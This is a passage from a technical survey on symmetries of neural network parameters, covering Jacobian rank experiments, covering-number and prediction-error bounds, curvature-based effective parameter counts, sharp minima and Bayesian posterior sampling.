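| Convolutional | 3,869 | 3,825 | 3,825 | 3,869 | 3,848.6 | 3,825 |
| Residual | 4,173 | 4,137 | 4,137 | 4,173 | 4,168.4 | 4,137 |

When the inputs crossed both bends, the HardTanh networks had no scaling symmetry and kept all S directions. When they crossed only the bend at 1, the fully connected networks lost one direction per neuron, as ReLU networks do. In the convolutional and residual networks, zero padding at the image edges broke part of the symmetry. Padding instead with the value that the modified scaling leaves unchanged restored it.

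The HardTanh control shows that the missing directions in the ReLU networks come from scaling, not from too few inputs. But the calibration ensured that neurons switched on and off within the data, which prevented the most common hidden symmetries. The experiment therefore confirms that networks can reach S − H, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Networks with random weights

Grigsby and colleagues measured how often uncalibrated networks reach the maximum possible rank. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 weight settings from a standard distribution for initializing ReLU networks, with small random biases. Each network had one output and an input as wide as its hidden layers. They computed the rank for each setting using a number of random inputs equal to 100 times the maximum rank. The smallest network, with three hidden layers of five neurons, has 95 parameters without an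 output bias and a maximum rank of 80, so they used 8,000 inputs.

The table shows the share of networks that reached S − H. Depth counts the layers of weights, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Apart from rounding errors, these shares are lower limits, because measuring on a finite set of inputs can only undercount the independent directions. Grigsby and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend on the number of inputs.

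They suggest that depth makes neurons' behaviour more variable, so more neurons either stay inactive or have their effects erased by later layers. Increasing width and input dimension together has the opposite effect, because folds in a higher-dimensional space are more likely to cross. When the input dimension stayed at five and only the hidden layers became wider, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly.

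A network can fall just short of the maximum. For example, if two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, the network loses only one independent direction. The largest network in the table, with depth 6 and width 15, has a maximum of 1,140. Of the networks this size, 95% fell short, but that includes any that lost a single direction, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of how much redundancy they had.

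In the architectures that often reached the maximum, the ranks clustered at values separated by roughly the width of the network. Grigsby and colleagues could not explain this spacing by neurons that never become active, because they calculated that each such neuron would lower the rank by twice the width. That calculation assumes that the neuron feeds a full hidden layer, but a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight. If it never becomes active, it lowers the rank by the number of its incoming weights plus one, beyond the reduction already due to scaling. At width 15 this is 16, which would fit the observed spacing.

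### Networks trained on images

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured the rank in networks with three hidden layers of w neurons each, trained on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, and the network has ten outputs, one per digit. They compared the rank on three sets of inputs: the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 inputs of random noise.

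At w = 30, the network has 25,720 parameters. Scaling removes 90 of them, or 0.35%, which leaves a maximum rank of 25,630. Before much training, the rank on noise was exactly 25,630. Over 3,000 epochs it fell to 24,769, which is 861 below the maximum. In most of the other training runs, the final rank on noise was at or very close to the maximum.

The rank on the training images was lower and fell throughout training, even though the network classified every training image correctly from epoch 120 onwards. The rank on the test images also fell, but more slowly.

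In a second experiment, they trained networks of different widths for 1,000 epochs each, from w = 1 with 809 parameters to w = 85 with 82,205. Networks with w = 12 or more made no errors on the training images, and their test error kept falling as width increased, from 10.1% at w = 12 to 5.8% at w = 85. Up to w = 25, the training and test images gave nearly the same rank, a little below the maximum. In wider networks, the rank on the training images dropped below the rank on the test images, and both ranks grew more and more slowly while the maximum kept rising almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

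The number of training images explains part of this levelling off. Each of the 6,000 images has ten outputs, which gives 60,000 rows in total, so the rank cannot exceed 60,000. The maximum passes 60,000 at w = 65. But the gap opened at w = 25, where the maximum is only about 21,000, and the rank's growth slowed in the same way on the test images, which give 200,000 rows.

The networks were also trained on corrupted data, in each case until they fitted every training example. Adding noise to the images raised the rank on the training images, almost to the maximum at the highest noise level. The rank on the test images, which also received noise, rose at lower noise levels. Replacing labels with random digits had a weaker effect. At w = 30, giving random labels to 4,500 of the 6,000 images raised the test error from 8% to 73%, but the ranks rose only over the first 500 random labels and then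 stayed roughly level. The increase in rank was clearer at widths of 50 and 60, especially on the training images.

### Why real images reveal fewer directions

Some of the shortfall comes from the images. Dozens of pixels near the edge are black in every MNIST image, so the weights on them are always multiplied by zero. Each of these pixels accounts for 30 missing directions when w = 30, so together they account for well over a thousand, far more than the 90 that scaling removes. Adding noise makes these pixels vary, which helps explain why it raised the rank so much.

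If no image activates a neuron in the first hidden layer, small changes to its 784 incoming weights, its bias and its 30 outgoing weights don't affect the network's outputs on those images. The measured number of independent directions therefore falls by 814, in addition to the one lost to the neuron's scaling. Real images also resemble one another, so they produce fewer activation patterns than random noise does, and more neurons switch on and off together.

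The images stayed the same during training, so none of this explains why the rank fell. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues propose that training tends to reach low-rank weight settings because of the shape of the set of outputs the network can produce. In their account, low-rank settings tend to produce outputs at the edge of this set. If the targets lie outside the set, the closest outputs are at the edge, so fitting the data leads to a low-rank setting. They call this geometry-induced implicit regularization.

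This can happen in the four-parameter network. Suppose the targets at the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. One ReLU cannot produce a peak, and the smallest squared error is 0.5. The weights a = −2, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = 0.5 give the outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which achieve this error. The neuron is then active only at the input 0, so the rank is two, although other weights give a rank of three.

The MNIST networks classified every training image correctly but could not match their targets exactly. Their last step, the softmax, turns ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the training loss never reaches zero. The evidence that this mechanism operates in large networks is the falling rank itself, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues have not proved that training must lower the rank.

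The softmax could also make the count fall in another way. Once a network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9999, changing the weights barely changes that probability, and a threshold may discard directions that still exist. The effect would be strongest on the training images, where the network is most confident. It would not arise if the rank was computed from the ten scores before the softmax. The paper defines the output as the probabilities, but the reported rank of 25,630 fits the scores better. Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, which removes another 31 directions from the count and lowers the exact maximum for probabilities to 25,599.

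The three experiments differ mainly in how well the inputs match the places where neurons switch on and off. Calibration moved those places into the range of the inputs, and every network reached S − H. With random weights, the match depends on chance, and a good match is more likely in wide, shallow networks with many inputs. The MNIST networks have these features, so their full rank on noise at the start of training agrees with the trend that Grigsby and colleagues found. They kept nearly all their directions on noise even after training. The large losses appeared on images, which cover only a small part of the input space.

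### The limit on network size

The largest network in these experiments has 82,205 parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that computing the rank of the finished table was the limiting step. Computing the gradients is less of an obstacle to using larger networks, since each row takes one backward pass. At w = 30, the table for the test images has 200,000 rows and 25,720 columns, which takes about 21 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, a table with as many rows as columns would take about 550 terabytes.

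One proposal is to compute the rank from the activation patterns instead of the gradients. The formula in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* supports this theoretically, but it still requires the rank of a map that depends on all the parameters, and the number of patterns grows quickly with network size.

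## What the symmetries do to bounds on statistical capacity

The rank describes the functions near one weight setting, while statistical capacity concerns all the functions an architecture can compute. Deng and colleagues proved that the largest possible rank, S − H, also determines how fast the covering number, a measure of capacity, grows as the required accuracy increases.

### Covering numbers

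Here, two functions are within ε of each other if their outputs differ by at most ε at every input under consideration. The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the family is within ε of at least one of them. Its logarithm is the metric entropy, which in base 2 is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a function in the family to within ε.

Consider the networks that compute a·ReLU(wx), where x lies between 0 and 1 and both weights lie between −1 and 1. If w is positive, the function is a line through the origin with slope aw. Otherwise, it is zero. The family therefore consists of the lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1. Two of these lines are within 0.01 of each other if their slopes differ by at most 0.01, so one line covers an interval of slopes of length 0.02. Covering all the slopes takes exactly 100 lines.

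Suppose we didn't notice this and covered the weights instead. An error of at most 0.005 in each weight changes the output by at most 0.01. Achieving that precision takes 200 values for each weight, or 40,000 combinations. Halving ε would quadruple the number of combinations but only double the covering number.

We can close the gap by rescaling. Whenever w is positive, we can set it to 1 and replace a with aw, which still lies between −1 and 1, so 100 values of a are enough. The family's covering number was always 100, and using the symmetry only improved our estimate of it.

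The limits on the weights are necessary because without them the slope could be any number, and no finite set of lines would cover the family.

### Counting points on a grid

The usual bound for larger networks comes from the same kind of grid. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, write out the argument for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and parameters between −B and B, where B is at least 1. Let D be the number of layers of weights and W the largest width. If no parameter changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most

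D·(W + 1)^D·B^(D−1)·δ.

We can therefore round every parameter to a grid fine enough to keep the output within ε of its original value. The number of grid values per parameter is proportional to 1/ε, so S parameters have at most (K/ε)^S combinations, where K depends on the architecture and B but not on ε. This is the standard bound of order ε^(−S).

K is large because the argument allows every rounding error to grow as much as possible in every layer. With ten layers of width 100 and B = 1, the factor in front of δ is about 10²¹. Keeping the output error below 0.01 then requires parameters accurate to about 10⁻²³.

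### Sorting the neurons

Many grid points give the same function because they differ only in the order of the neurons. In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Guohao Shen kept only the settings in which the biases of each hidden layer are in descending order. Covering this region, which has 1/G of the original volume, gives a bound of order ε^(−S)/G. The bound holds for any activation, such as tanh, whose slope stays bounded over the values it receives. The jumps caused by sorting don't affect this bound, because a cover needs only one representative of each function.

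Dividing by G slightly overstates the reduction when neurons can have equal settings. Suppose each of three neurons has 100 possible settings. There are 1,000,000 ordered lists of three, and a sixth of that is about 166,667. But a list with exactly two equal neurons has only three different orderings, and one with three equal neurons has only one. The number of lists that differ by more than their order is therefore 171,700.

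Deng and colleagues account for ties with Burnside's lemma, by which the number of equivalence classes equals the average, over all G reorderings, of the number of grid points each reordering leaves unchanged. With three neurons, leaving the order alone preserves all 1,000,000 lists. Each of the three swaps preserves the 10,000 lists in which the swapped neurons are equal. Each of the two cyclic shifts preserves the 100 lists in which all three neurons are equal. The total is 1,030,200, and dividing it by the six reorderings gives 171,700 classes.

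Ties are so rare on a fine grid that the correction hardly matters, but it can't be ignored on a coarse one. For a large enough ε, Shen's formula falls below one, which is impossible for a covering number. Deng and colleagues restrict ε to at most 2B and absorb the correction into the constant.

### Moving the weights to the faces of a cube

Sorting leaves a smaller region of the cube of possible weight settings, but that region still has S dimensions. To lower the exponent, Deng and colleagues use rescaling to move every setting onto a face of the cube, where some parameters are fixed at B or −B.

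For one hidden layer, the procedure multiplies each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the largest factor that keeps them all within the limits. One of them then equals B or −B. The factor is at least 1, so the outgoing weights only shrink and also stay within the limits. Take B = 4 in the running example:

| Neuron | Factor | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1) → 2 | 2 | (2, 4, −2) → 1 |
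| (3, −1, −1) → −1 | 4/3 | (4, −4/3, −4/3) → −3/4 |
| (−2, 1, 1) → 4 | 2 | (−4, 2, 2) → 2 |

Each neuron now has one parameter at 4 or −4 and three that can still vary. Including the output bias, ten parameters can vary. The parameter at the limit and its sign differ between networks, which gives six possibilities for each neuron, plus a seventh for neurons whose incoming parameters are all zero. At most 7³ = 343 faces, each with at most ten dimensions, therefore replace the 13-dimensional cube. The number of faces doesn't depend on ε, so it affects the constant in the bound but not the exponent.

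In a deeper fully connected network, one can choose the scaling factors layer by layer, starting from the first hidden layer, because scaling up a neuron's incoming weights only shrinks the weights that the next layer receives from it. Residual networks need more care because the inner channels of a block take input from and send output to channels that share a scaling factor. Deng and colleagues find all the factors together with a shortest-path calculation that treats a weight of size |θ| as a distance of log(B/|θ|).

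Reordering neurons maps the collection of faces onto itself, so the two reductions can be combined. One places a grid on the faces that is also unchanged by reordering and keeps one point from each class. The covering number is then at most

(K/ε)^(S−H) / G.

For a fully connected network with L hidden layers and B at least 1, the constant is K = 12(L + 1)·R·(2B)^(L+2)·d₀·d₁·…·d_L, where R is the larger of 1 and the largest absolute value of an input. A bound of the same form holds for convolutional and residual networks, with other factors in place of the widths.

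### Whether the bound could be lower still

Deng and colleagues prove that the exponent S − H in the upper bound cannot be reduced further for any architecture they consider with at least two channels in each hidden layer. They construct a weight setting where S − H parameters have independent effects on the output, then choose a grid of nearby settings whose functions are all more than 2ε apart. No function can be within ε of two of them, so the covering number is at least the number of grid points, which is of order ε^(−(S−H)) for a fixed architecture.

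This argument uses only one small region of weight space, so it cannot be used to find the factor 1/G. Finding it requires measuring the (S − H)-dimensional volume of the whole set of functions. Adding up the volume over all the faces counts almost every function G times, once for each ordering of its neurons, provided that no other weight settings compute the same function. Dividing by G gives the true volume. In the limit of small ε, the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the set is proportional to this volume, so the lower bound also contains the factor 1/G.

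The proviso is generic identifiability, which means that almost every parameter setting with the maximum rank is identifiable among the settings with that rank. Networks with one hidden layer satisfy it, but it is not known which deeper architectures do. If up to m equivalence classes can represent the same function, the factor in the lower bound becomes 1/(mG).

For a fixed architecture, G is a constant, so a factor of 1/G in both bounds would mean little if the other constants were arbitrary. The factor is meaningful here because the constant in the lower bound comes from the volume before dividing by G. Dividing by G corrects a real overcount, although the constants in the upper and lower bounds still differ.

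The exponent is less certain without positive scaling. For HardTanh and other piecewise-linear activations with several bends, the upper bound still has exponent S. Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound for wide enough layers and a large enough B, but its exponent is only (S − H)/7, or (S − H)/4 if all hidden widths are even. The correct exponent is probably S, because their HardTanh networks that crossed both bends had rank S, and the argument with a grid of well-separated functions would turn a parameter setting with that rank into a lower bound with exponent S.

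### A hidden layer of 128 neurons

Both reductions can look enormous. For a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, accounting for reordering divides the bound by 128!, or about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵. Shen compares this with an upper estimate of 10⁸² for the number of atoms in the known universe. Accounting for scaling lowers the exponent by 128, which at ε = 0.01 divides the bound by another 100¹²⁸ = 10²⁵⁶, as Deng and colleagues calculate.

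The second figure counts only the powers of ε, but the bound has K/ε as its base, so lowering the exponent also removes 128 factors of K. With a single input between 0 and 1 and B = 1, K is 24,576, and the total reduction from scaling is a factor of about 10⁸¹⁸.

These factors have to be compared with the size of the bound. The table shows the bound at ε = 0.01 as a power of ten, for networks with one input and with 784 inputs. K is constant within each column.

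| Symmetries used | 1 input (S = 385) | 784 inputs (S = 100,609) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^2,460 | 10^934,137 |
| Reordering | 10^2,245 | 10^933,922 |
| Scaling | 10^1,642 | 10^932,949 |
| Both | 10^1,427 | 10^932,733 |

The symmetries remove 42% of the logarithm of the covering number with one input, mostly through scaling, and 0.15% with 784 inputs. Bounds on prediction error depend on this logarithm, called the metric entropy, rather than directly on the covering number.

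Only scaling affects the exponent, because the factor from scaling grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the factor from reordering is G for every ε.

### Wide networks

In a network with L hidden layers of W neurons each, the main term in the metric entropy for small ε is about LW²·log(1/ε), since there are about LW² parameters. Accounting for scaling subtracts LW·log(1/ε), and accounting for reordering subtracts log G, which is about LW·log W. As fractions of the main term, these reductions are 1/W and log W/(W·log(1/ε)). Both go to zero as the layers get wider, and Deng and colleagues call them lower-order corrections in wide networks.

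For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the powers of ε alone contribute a factor of about 10^20,000,000 to the bound at ε = 0.01. Accounting for scaling lowers that exponent by 20,000 and accounting for reordering lowers it by about 25,700, a total reduction of 0.23%.

Ou and Bölcskei reached a related conclusion without using any symmetry. They proved that the metric entropy of fully connected ReLU networks with width at most W and at most D layers of weights is at most

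C·W²D·log((W + 1)^D·B^D/ε),

and, if W and D are both at least 60, at least the same expression with a smaller constant c in place of C. Neither constant depends on the width, the depth, B or ε. The lower bound concerns the functions themselves, so it limits what any symmetry could achieve. No way of merging equivalent weight settings, including ones nobody has discovered, can reduce the metric entropy below a fixed fraction of what a plain grid gives.

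The proof of the lower bound uses simpler functions that the networks can compute, which are piecewise linear functions of one input with evenly spaced breakpoints. The height at each breakpoint can be chosen independently, which makes it easy to count how many of these functions are far apart. The number of breakpoints grows in proportion to W²D, as does the number of parameters.

However, the fixed fraction is small. The proof gives C = 30, and for a network with 60 layers of width 60, which has more than 200,000 parameters, it uses functions with only nine breakpoints. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and say they could be improved. These constants are much too far apart to distinguish S from S − H, which is at least half of S. Their result shows how capacity grows with width and depth, while Deng and colleagues give the exact exponent for one architecture as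 ε goes to zero.

### What this means for prediction error

The excess risk of a trained network is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss that any network in the family could achieve. For a network that minimizes the training loss on n independent examples, Deng and colleagues derive bounds from the metric entropy. With K and G as before, the entropy is at most

(S − H)·log(K/ε) − log G.

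For a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the prediction, the excess risk is at most proportional to the square root of an entropy term of this form divided by n. If the difference between a network's loss and the best network's loss also varies less as the network's risk approaches the minimum, the bound improves to the entropy at an accuracy of about 1/n, divided by n. The symmetries make the numerator smaller in both cases, but they change the dependence on n only through S − H, the multiplier of the logarithm. Deng and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the rates 1/√n and 1/n in the worst case, except possibly by a logarithmic factor in the second.

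S − H has a more direct meaning when the data come from a network in the family, with normally distributed noise of variance s² added to its output. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients and n examples, the average squared error of the fitted function is s²p/n. Deng and colleagues prove that for networks of a fixed size, the worst-case error of any method is at least about s²(S − H)/n when n is large. For the running example with s² = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.001, the error of a linear model with 10 coefficients rather than 13. Least squares achieves this error up to a constant and a factor of log n.

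With realistic amounts of data, the constant matters more than the symmetries. If the true function and the fitted one both stay between −1 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 4. For the network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, with B = 1, a noise variance of 1 and 60,000 examples, Deng and colleagues' bound for least squares is about 3,349, even if the family contains the true function. If the bound didn't account for the symmetries, it would be about 3,353. Either version would need about 63 million examples to fall below 4. Shen also acknowledges that such bounds can be vacuous when a network has far more parameters than the data require.

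Ou and Bölcskei used tighter covering bounds and a sharper error analysis to remove a factor of log⁶ n from the best known bound on how many examples deep networks need to learn a Lipschitz function (one whose slope is limited). Improvements that affect the rate have come from techniques like these rather than from merging equivalent weights.

The bounds with S − H and G apply unusually widely because the covering number compares functions at every input, not only at the training examples. Deng and colleagues use this to extend the bounds to training against adversarial changes to the inputs, data that aren't independent, and test data from a different distribution than the training data.

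### Measures that depend only on the functions

Learning theory has several other measures of capacity. The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a network's output is positive. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. The pseudodimension extends this to numerical outputs by giving each input its own threshold. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-matching function in the family fits random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the inputs, averaged over many assignments.

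In the family a·ReLU(wx), a single positive input can be classified either way, but two positive inputs are always classified the same way. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and so is the pseudodimension. If all 100 inputs in a sample equal 1, the Rademacher complexity is about 0.08. These values depend only on the family being the set of lines with slopes from −1 to 1, so they are the same whether we describe a line by two weights or by its slope.

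For any network, the quotient only relabels the weight settings, so all three measures keep their values, as the covering number does. An upper bound can improve if its proof counts weight settings, because such a proof may count the same function many times.

Some bounds can improve only slightly in this way. For piecewise-linear networks with S parameters and depth L, Deng and colleagues cite upper bounds on the VC dimension of order SL·log S and lower bounds of order SL·log(S/L). In these ReLU networks, each of the H scalable units has at least two incoming parameters, so S − H is at least S/2. Replacing S by S − H would therefore change the bounds by at most a constant factor, and they are stated only up to constant factors. Other bounds use the norms of the weight matrices instead of counting settings, and Shen warns that the factor 1/G may not carry over to them.

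Deng and colleagues start from the view that the number of parameters, S, overstates the complexity of the functions. This is correct for the exponent of the covering number and for the error in noisy regression, where S − H replaces S and their lower bounds show that the difference is real. But the overstatement is only a fraction H/S, which is tiny unless each neuron has few inputs. The VC dimension can even exceed S, because its lower bound grows with depth as well as with S.

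The symmetries are therefore a poor explanation for why very large networks learn well. Shen suggests that they might help explain why larger networks are easier to train, because with B fixed, the volume of the sorted region, (2B)^S/G, goes to zero as a layer widens. This limit is correct if the other layers stay the same, but the volume starts to shrink only at widths far outside any practical range. With 784 inputs, one hidden layer, one output and B = 1, adding the d₁-th neuron multiplies the volume by 2⁷⁸⁶/d₁, so the volume grows until the layer has about 4 × 10²³⁶ neurons. If two or more hidden layers widen together, S grows faster than log G, and the volume does not go to zero.

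## Counting effective parameters from curvature and Bayesian evidence

Capacity bounds describe an architecture before training. After training, one can ask how many of the parameters the data have determined. In 1992 David MacKay proposed answering this with the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum.

### MacKay's count

MacKay's Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The prior is usually a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α for each weight, where α is the prior precision. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, which puts more probability on weights that fit the data.

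The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the Hessian, has S perpendicular directions with curvatures λ₁, …, λ_S. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the data's probability, the posterior variance in direction i is about 1/(λᵢ + α), down from 1/α. The data have removed a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) of the variance, and MacKay's effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions:

λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + … + λ_S/(λ_S + α).

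A direction counts as almost one parameter if its curvature is far above α, and as almost none if its curvature is far below α. With α = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5 parameters.

Maddox and colleagues note that training usually produces a few large curvatures and many close to zero, so the count can be far below S. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) examined networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons, using 1,000 MNIST digits. The largest curvatures followed the same pattern in all four networks, although the number of parameters grew about sevenfold. Symmetries can't explain this, because S − H also grew about sevenfold.

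*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the Gauss–Newton approximation, which computes the curvature from the first derivatives of the network's outputs. The effective number of parameters then cannot exceed the number of training examples times the number of outputs, which is also the upper limit on the batch functional dimension.

### One function with two counts

A network that computes a·ReLU(wx), trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, has squared error (aw − 1)² when w is positive. Every setting with positive w and aw = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian there has rows (2w², 2) and (2, 2a²), so the curvatures are 2(a² + w²) and 0.

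| Setting | Curvatures | Count with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, w = 1 | 4 and 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| a = 10, w = 0.1 | about 200 and 0 | 200/201 ≈ 0.995 |

The rescaling direction has zero curvature, so it adds nothing to the count in either row. Rescaling changes only the other direction's contribution, which ranges from 0.8 at the balanced setting up to a limit of 1. More data shrink the difference between the rows. A hundred copies of the example multiply the curvatures by 100 and give counts of 0.9975 and 0.99995.

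The two counts differ because the weights changed scale but the prior didn't. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* also gives a more general definition that allows a different prior precision for each weight. If we rescale the prior along with the weights, the count stays at 0.8.

Training with the penalty that corresponds to the prior, (α/2)(a² + w²), can also inflate the count. With α = 0.1, the best setting is a = w ≈ 0.975, where the loss still has a slope and its curvatures are 3.7 and 0.1. The second curvature equals α, so the rescaling direction counts as half a parameter, and the total is 1.47 even though the function can change in only one way. The Gauss–Newton approximation avoids this error because it gives curvatures of 3.8 and 0, for a total of 0.97.

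### Sharp minima and gradient scores

The same ambiguity affects a popular explanation of why trained networks predict well on new data. In this explanation, SGD tends to find flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly, and these generalize better than sharp ones. Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) that changing the parameters can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. In the example above, a = 1,000 and w = 0.001 give a curvature of about two million but the same predictions as a = w = 1.

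This argument shows that raw curvature can't determine how well a function generalizes. Flatness could still be informative among the settings that training reaches, if their scales are similar. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines these scales in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and multiplying one by c while dividing the other by c leaves the output unchanged. In eight public models, balancing the pairs took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077.

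Even mild rescaling can change the results of methods that rely on gradients. Some pruning methods, for example, remove the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Kim rescaled models without changing their predictions and compared the head rankings before and after in 66 tests. The median overlap between the top three heads was one in three. In one sentence-sentiment classifier, the two rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. Accuracy was 94.84% after pruning with one ranking and 50.92%, about the level of guessing, with the other. Balancing the matrices first made the choices identical in every test.

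### Curvature on the quotient

Measuring curvature on the quotient avoids the ambiguity, but it requires a distance between classes. Dong and Cheng use the change in the network's outputs on the training inputs, which is zero when a neuron is rescaled. They call the curvature of the loss relative to this distance the effective Hessian. They prove that a point where the loss has zero gradient is a strict local minimum, apart from equivalent settings, if the effective Hessian is positive in every direction there. In the example, the distance is the change in p = aw, and the loss (p − 1)² has curvature 2 however a and w are rescaled.

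Under this definition, every direction has an effective curvature of exactly 2 at a perfect fit under mean squared error, because the loss and the distance measure the same change in outputs. MacKay's formula would then give an effective parameter count of 2(S − H)/(2 + α) and could no longer separate well-determined directions from poorly determined ones. The definition also requires the training outputs to change along all S − H directions, which is impossible if there are fewer than S − H outputs.

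Dong and Cheng experimented on networks with one hidden layer that square the sum inside each neuron. Such a network computes xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q, so the entries of Q can be used as coordinates on the quotient. They trained a network almost to zero error, then reordered and rescaled its neurons. Rescaling changed the ordinary curvatures, especially the small ones, but the curvatures with respect to Q stayed the same to numerical precision.

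A second experiment measured how fast gradient descent lowered the loss from many nearby settings. The size of the curvature in Q predicted this speed better than the condition number of the ordinary Hessian, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. This comparison isn't like for like, because it sets the size of the curvature in Q against the unevenness of the curvature in the Hessian. The equivalent settings in this test also differed only by mild rescaling, whereas the Path-SGD experiments showed that strong rescaling changes training speed.

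Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, connects curvature on the quotient to prediction error. The paper defines quotient flatness as the sum of the curvatures there, so a larger value means a sharper minimum. At a perfect fit under squared loss, it equals the average squared length of the gradient of the output over the training examples. The argument has three steps:

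1. Suppose that one step of SGD on the quotient does not, on average, enlarge small deviations from a perfect fit. The quotient flatness is then at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the learning rate.
2. A small quotient flatness limits how fast the output changes with the input at the training examples.
3. If most new inputs lie close to training inputs, and the network is linear around each of them, this limits the error on new data.

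Miyagawa tested the first step on a ReLU network with ten neurons and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied the bound. For the third step, Miyagawa trained 32 networks with 6 to 40 neurons. All 28 that fitted the data had errors below the bound, but the test inputs came from small balls around the training inputs, which guaranteed the closeness that the theorem assumes. Miyagawa acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that the exact formula for flatness fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

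The theory also applies to SGD on the quotient, which takes different steps from ordinary SGD on the weights. Removing the symmetries doesn't determine how to measure distance. If the target in the example is 3 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum is 2 when we measure distance by p and 18 when we measure it by log p. Quotient flatness therefore depends on the choice of distance, even though it doesn't depend on which weights represent the function.

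### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian statistics has another way to charge for parameters, and it doesn't depend on distances. The evidence for a model is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. A model with many parameters spreads its prior over many functions, so little of the prior falls on those that fit. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the expected loss curves upwards in every direction. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the standard approximation for regular models with n independent examples:

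−log(evidence) ≈ −log(probability of the data at the best fit) + (S/2)·log n.

The last term is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It arises because the posterior width of each parameter shrinks like 1/√n, so the share of the prior that still fits the data shrinks like n^(−S/2).

Permutations affect this calculation only through a constant. The posterior has G identical peaks, one for each ordering of the neurons. An approximation around a single peak therefore has to be multiplied by G, which adds log G to the log evidence. If the peaks overlap, the correction is smaller. Working on the quotient doesn't change the evidence, because restricting the weights to one ordering leaves only one peak but multiplies the prior density there by G.

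For the ReLU network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, log G is about 496. With 60,000 examples, the BIC penalty is about 553,000. Accounting for rescaling lowers this penalty by ½ log n for each hidden neuron, or about 704 in total, and the reduction grows with the number of examples.

A Gaussian prior isn't invariant to rescaling, because it gives small weights higher density. With α = 1, its density at a = w = 1 is about e⁴⁹ times its density at a = 10 and w = 0.1. Most of the posterior along the curve aw = 1 therefore lies near the balanced setting. The prior on the weights also implies a non-Gaussian prior on the quotient. If a and w are independent standard normal variables, the density of their product is about 0.134 at 1 and grows without limit as the product approaches zero.

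An ℓ₂ penalty corresponds to the same prior, so it should in principle select the balanced member of each class. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* tested this on a small image network with 392 parameters. The network was trained with such a penalty but never reached the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling would have allowed. Trained networks therefore still vary by rescaling, even when the penalty breaks the symmetry.

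### Sampling from the posterior

Bayesian predictions average over many weight settings from the posterior, usually drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Visiting the same network with its neurons reordered adds no new predictions to the average. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* concludes that several short chains in parallel, each of which can find a different function, use computing time better than one long chain. It also recommends checking whether the chains agree on functions instead of weights. Two chains in differently ordered copies could differ in every weight and still give identical predictions.

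*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* evaluated approximations of the posterior by comparing 100 samples from each method with a reference set of 1,000 independently trained networks. It made the comparison before and after removing symmetries by sorting the neurons and fixing their scales. Removing the symmetries changed the ranking of the methods. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, among the five methods that start from a single trained network, dropout was closest to the reference before the symmetries were removed and third closest afterward. An ensemble of independently trained networks had a distance of zero in both comparisons, but the reference also consisted of independently trained networks, which gave the ensemble an advantage.

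The same experiments suggest that permutations explain little of the variety in the posterior. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, predictions differed by similar amounts from pair to pair, and no two training runs appeared to have found the same function. If most runs had reached reordered copies of one solution, their predictions would have agreed.

More recently, *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers that stay close to one trained setting and so don't need to deal with distant copies. These samplers are meant to measure how much room there is around that setting.

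### The learning coefficient

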